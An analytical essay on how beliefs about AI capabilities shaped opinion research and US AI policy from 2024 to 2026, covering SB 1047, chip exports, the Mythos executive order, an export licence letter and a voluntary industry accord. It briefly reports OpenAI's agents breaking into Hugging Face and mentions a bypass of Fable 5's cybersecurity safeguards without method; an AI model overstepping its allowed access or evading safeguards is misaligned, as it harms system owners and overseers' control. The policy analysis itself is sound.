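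Recent opinion research on regulation usually measures perceived risk or trust, but not beliefs about what AI can do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers several countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India and the United States, and relates support for regulation to how risky people think AI is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to test whether perceived risk and trust in AI, companies and government predict support for slowing or banning AI. People can consider AI risky because it is powerful or because it makes mistakes, so neither study can distinguish people who want regulation for Marcus's reasons from those who want it because they fear superintelligence. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 measures both beliefs about what AI can do and support for rules against catastrophic misuse.

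Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in a 2023 survey, Americans' median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was five years, and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. These totals don't show how many people held both views. If exactly half of respondents expected superintelligence within five years, the share who also wanted a ban could be anywhere from 13% to 50% of all respondents.

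### Why correlation can't show which belief came first

Suppose a future poll found that people who think little of AI's abilities also oppose regulation. They might oppose it because they see nothing to regulate, or they might dislike regulation in general and find it comfortable to believe that AI is weak. Something else, such as political outlook or an employer, might also shape both opinions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences of its own, found that right-wing members of the American public were less likely to want governments to regulate such systems now. Politics could produce a similar pattern in a poll about cyberattacks, regardless of how capable people thought the models were.

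Combining groups with different typical opinions can also make those opinions look correlated, even if they are unrelated within each group. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship programme, and they differed from the academics on nearly every question.

More elaborate statistics don't remove the difficulty. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed a representative German survey from 2023 using Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which answers help predict others. They can show that two opinions are connected only through a third. But when a survey questions people only once, diagrams with arrows pointing in opposite directions often fit the answers equally well.

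An experiment can test whether changing people's beliefs about AI changes their views on policy. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told randomly chosen groups that transformative AI would arrive at different dates, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people given earlier dates worried slightly more about losing their jobs, but their support for government responses such as retraining did not meaningfully change.

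This is some evidence against a strong effect of capability beliefs on policy preferences, though less than it seems. The message barely changed how soon people expected job losses, so the experiment couldn't show what policies they would want if they did expect them sooner. It was also about employment, and voters might react differently to evidence that a model can break into a hospital's network. Following the same people over time, as FRI does, could at least show whether their forecasts change before their policy views, unless an event like the attack on Hugging Face changes both at once.

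## How capability assessments entered government decisions

Officials, unlike most survey respondents, have to act on their views about AI, and they often put their reasons in writing. Those reasons may not be the real ones. But if officials did little about AI's risks because they thought its abilities were limited, they should have done more as evidence of those abilities grew. American decisions from 2024 to 2026 allow a rough test of that prediction.

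### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI from causing catastrophic harm. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt certain safeguards, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, criticised the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Some politicians opposed it because nobody had observed the harms it addressed.

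Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without claiming that AI was too weak to be dangerous. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of what they can do and how that is changing.

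Newsom's main example was the bill's threshold, which was based on a model's cost and the computation used to train it. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that developers of large models would face strict standards even for basic functions. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Newsom was accusing it of going both too far and not far enough.

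Newsom's two criticisms are compatible, since a size threshold can cover harmless uses of a large model while missing a small model that is dangerous. AISLE's later experiments, in which cheap models recognised serious software flaws, give him some support. But the first models to complete AISI's simulated attacks came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose largest models were the bill's most obvious targets.

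Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He announced that Li and other experts would help produce the analysis he had found missing, and Google thanked him for his leadership, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* reports that a trade group, the Consumer Technology Association, urged Newsom in August 2025 to oppose Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it the following month. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is closer to the process rules that Casper and his colleagues recommend when evidence is limited. Newsom's demand for evidence delayed regulation and was followed by a milder law, but he did not use that demand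 to avoid regulating altogether.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a faulty system for choosing between its versions, tight usage limits and a personality that many users disliked. The publication Transformer predicted that policymakers would take the disappointment as a sign that AI progress was slowing and feel less urgency to prepare for much more powerful systems. It considered that inference mistaken because GPT-5 was not much larger than its predecessors and its performance fitted METR's existing trend. David Sacks's post rejecting the "Doomer narratives" followed within days (Fortune, 2025).

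There is some evidence that the mood in Washington changed. In *GPT-5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten as saying that many people who barely use AI had been asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Mowshowitz also quotes a Financial Times report that analysts believed Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant worldwide. Both are secondhand impressions, and neither identifies an official who changed a decision because of GPT-5.

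Mowshowitz himself objected that the administration had been pursuing market share for months. It had repealed a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws had also brought their proposal to the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). GPT-5's disappointing launch in August came too late to have caused either the repeal or the push for a ban.

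An effect on later decisions is harder to rule out. That August, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China if the government received 15% of the revenue. But the White House's technology staff had reportedly not vetted the arrangement, so an official assessment of AI progress probably had little to do with it. In September, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, defended chip sales by arguing that they take revenue from Chinese companies such as Huawei and slow their development. His argument does not depend on whether AI is advancing quickly or has stalled. Dario Amodei argued that the same chips would help improve Chinese models, as Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports.

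In December 2025 Trump agreed to license the sale of a more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, to approved Chinese customers. Two months later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) gave a deflationary argument for the decision. It argued that strict export controls make sense if a short lead could let the United States reach superintelligence first. But it held that AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall", so American firms were losing a huge market for little benefit. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, opposed the sales but agreed that much depends on whether superintelligence is near.

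That was the commentator's reasoning, not the administration's stated reason. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If officials had been following the commentary's logic, they should then have reconsidered the exports, but the clearest tightening came in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. By then, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to how the department policed chip sales.

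By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 of the chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Worries about AI's abilities may have contributed to the delay without anyone saying so publicly.

### From Mythos to the June order

Officials took Mythos Preview seriously from the start. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading bankers and other financial executives to discuss it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. In May, Vice President JD Vance said a "bad actor" could use Mythos to exploit software weaknesses, the Miami Herald reports.

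On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would allow companies to release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Such an order would have been a demanding form of licensing.

The draft that leaked later that month was much weaker. Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 90 days before release, and some in the industry wanted to cut that to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he postponed the ceremony because he feared the policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to the San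 Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Technology executives had also opposed the draft, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Trump signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Its main terms for frontier models are:

- Within 60 days, federal agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

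- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

- Developers may also work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

- Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

Many news reports described the 30 days as a period before public release, but they come before release to selected partners. If a company gives a model to those partners two months before it goes on general sale, the government could have it a month before that, three months ahead of the public. The order is therefore slightly more generous to government testers than the reports suggested, if the developer chooses to take part.

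The NSA's benchmark also avoids Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because it selects models by what they can do rather than how much computation went into them. But a company takes on no new obligations when its model crosses the threshold. CSIS doubted that much would change in practice, since the main developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

The other half of the order concerned defence. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could share newly found software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. Agencies also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had complained that resilience measures much like these were missing. The order provided no new money, however, and only told officials to look for existing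 grants that might pay for AI tools to detect flaws.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI plan of July 2025, thought even this went too far. Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order* quotes him as writing that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". The order's ban on licensing applies only to that section, and a later president could easily attach duties to the same benchmark. Within ten days, the government used an older law to require a licence for two models.

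### The licence requirement of 12 June

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", a notice that one company needs a licence for exports the general rules might otherwise allow. The letter barred Anthropic from providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere without a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) noted.

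Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this was the only way to be sure of complying. To disable the models for only some customers, the company would have had to know every user's nationality.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws, but it considered the problem narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Officials seem to have already assumed that the model was capable, and their new information was about its safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, because a capable model with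 weak safeguards is more dangerous than either fact alone suggests. But Anthropic had not seen the evidence, so it could not dispute it.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), the department first allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, then ended the restriction on 30 June. It had lasted 18 days. Fable 5's capabilities probably changed little in that time, so the department is unlikely to have ended the restriction because it lowered its estimate of them.

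LeCun's comparison of restrictions on open models to the Ottoman restrictions on printing partly fits this episode, because the government denied people a general-purpose tool on account of their nationality and not for anything they had done. But customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and the government dropped the restriction in less than three weeks. A more practical objection is that the directive treated a British hospital's security team the same as a foreign intelligence service, and so took a useful tool away from defenders.

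### A classified benchmark and a voluntary accord

The order of 2 June set a deadline of 1 August for the NSA's benchmark and the voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark is classified. Publishing it may show attackers which abilities to look for and let companies train their models to pass, but keeping it secret prevents outsiders from knowing how capable a model must be before officials consider it dangerous. If the government never designates a model as "covered", the public won't know whether the models fell short or the threshold was too high.

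On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except where a statute uses the old term. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which is broad enough to include a program that recommends films. The new name alone therefore does not show that the government accepts the most dramatic claims about AI. The order puts no obligations on companies, but it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which Congress would have to pass.

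The same day, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controlling and auditing frontier models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The commitments became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they agreed:

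- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will make sure that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

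These measures are suited to accidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where the developer was not watching closely enough. They would do less to stop a customer from deliberately misusing a model, and none of the reported milestones mentions biological weapons. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as is normal in finance, but they face no penalties for ignoring the accord, whereas a bank can be penalized for ignoring its auditor.

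The accord might still gain some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing an AI company after an attack could argue that the company failed to take precautions its competitors had publicly agreed to. Sacks, who prefers liability to licensing, might welcome that.

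### State laws and the next Congress

The Trump administration has put more legal pressure on states that regulate AI than on the companies that build it. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws lost access to part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

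Opposition to state AI laws has had mixed results. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though a trade group had asked for a veto. These laws deal mostly with ordinary uses of AI, so the disputes are weak evidence of how officials rate the risk of catastrophe.

The argument for overriding state laws doesn't depend on a low opinion of AI either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed Connecticut's law, estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes, and that revenue would disappear if AI turned out to be useless.

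In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their draft of June 2026 would have overridden certain state laws for three years, and that a safety group criticised it for doing too little about advanced AI. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold Sacks later criticised in Anthropic's draft bill. The act would bar states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports.

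On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed to turn this limit into a minimum. Suppose, for illustration, that federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three. The July version would override the state's deadline, while the new one would leave it in force. Trahan also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, which suggests that she takes fast progress seriously. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

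Even Ball, who opposes licensing, had said in August 2025 that companies should not escape state laws and lawsuits just by publishing a few documents about their models. He thought no American would find that just. Someone can therefore oppose government approval of models and still want companies to accept real duties in exchange for a national standard.

A bipartisan group in the House has also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate serious incidents and advise Congress how to respond. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so a legislator responding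 to voters could reasonably conclude that they were worried about electricity bills, not bioweapons. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four fewer than they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### Three explanations of official reluctance

Low estimates of AI's abilities explain little of the federal reluctance to regulate in 2026, at least on cyberattacks. Vance warned about Mythos in May, and the June order is based on the assumption that some models will be dangerous enough to need special handling. Sacks compared Mythos to a cyber weapon and still opposed an approval agency. Newsom had similarly accepted in 2024 that catastrophe was possible and vetoed the bill anyway. The deflationary explanation fits August 2025 best, but the administration had opposed most AI rules before then.

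The June order never mentions biological weapons, and its benchmark measures only cyber abilities. Officials gave no reason for the omission. They may have doubted that models help much with biology, or they may have thought it more effective to regulate DNA suppliers, as they did in November.

Competition with China is the best-supported explanation in the record, because Trump cited America's technological lead when he postponed the May signing. But the same concern can lead to opposite decisions. It was a reason to spare American companies a 90-day review, and it could equally have been a reason to keep Fable 5 away from foreigners. Officials also disagree about what winning means. Selling China chips is risky if the goal is to have better models than China, but it makes sense if the goal is to outsell Huawei. Because competition with China can explain almost any decision, the explanation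 needs specific evidence each time, as there is for May.

Distrust of the companies asking for rules is the weakest of the three as a general explanation. Sacks and LeCun have both accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which may explain why some officials resist that company's proposals. Ball, who left the White House in August 2025, recalled that people in the Biden administration had treated safety advocates as "useful idiots" for a political agenda. But an administration that distrusted AI companies in general would hardly let them hire their own auditors. CSIS draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that technology executives have enough influence over the White House to hold up its policies. The May postponement supports this too, though the executives' influence is hard to separate from the president's own concern because they themselves warned about China.

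Officials who doubt predictions of catastrophe but still accept intervention are less common, but Sacks is one. After mocking these predictions for a year, he defended the June directive, which was harsher than the voluntary testing many safety advocates would have accepted.

Comparing decisions can show more about their causes than reading officials' stated reasons. Between 21 May and 2 June, the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although nobody published evidence in that time that Mythos was less dangerous than before. Something other than the model's ability must explain most of that change. The assessment may still have mattered, because without Mythos there would probably have been no order to weaken. Officials may act because they learn of a dangerous ability, while economic and political pressures determine how much they do.

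This method misses cases where an assessment led officials not to act. An adviser who reads that AI is overhyped and therefore never proposes a rule leaves no veto message or leaked draft, so the public record probably understates the influence of deflationary assessments. The NSA's benchmark could eventually provide a better test by showing whether the government treats a model differently once it crosses a known level of ability, but only officials can make that comparison while the results remain classified.
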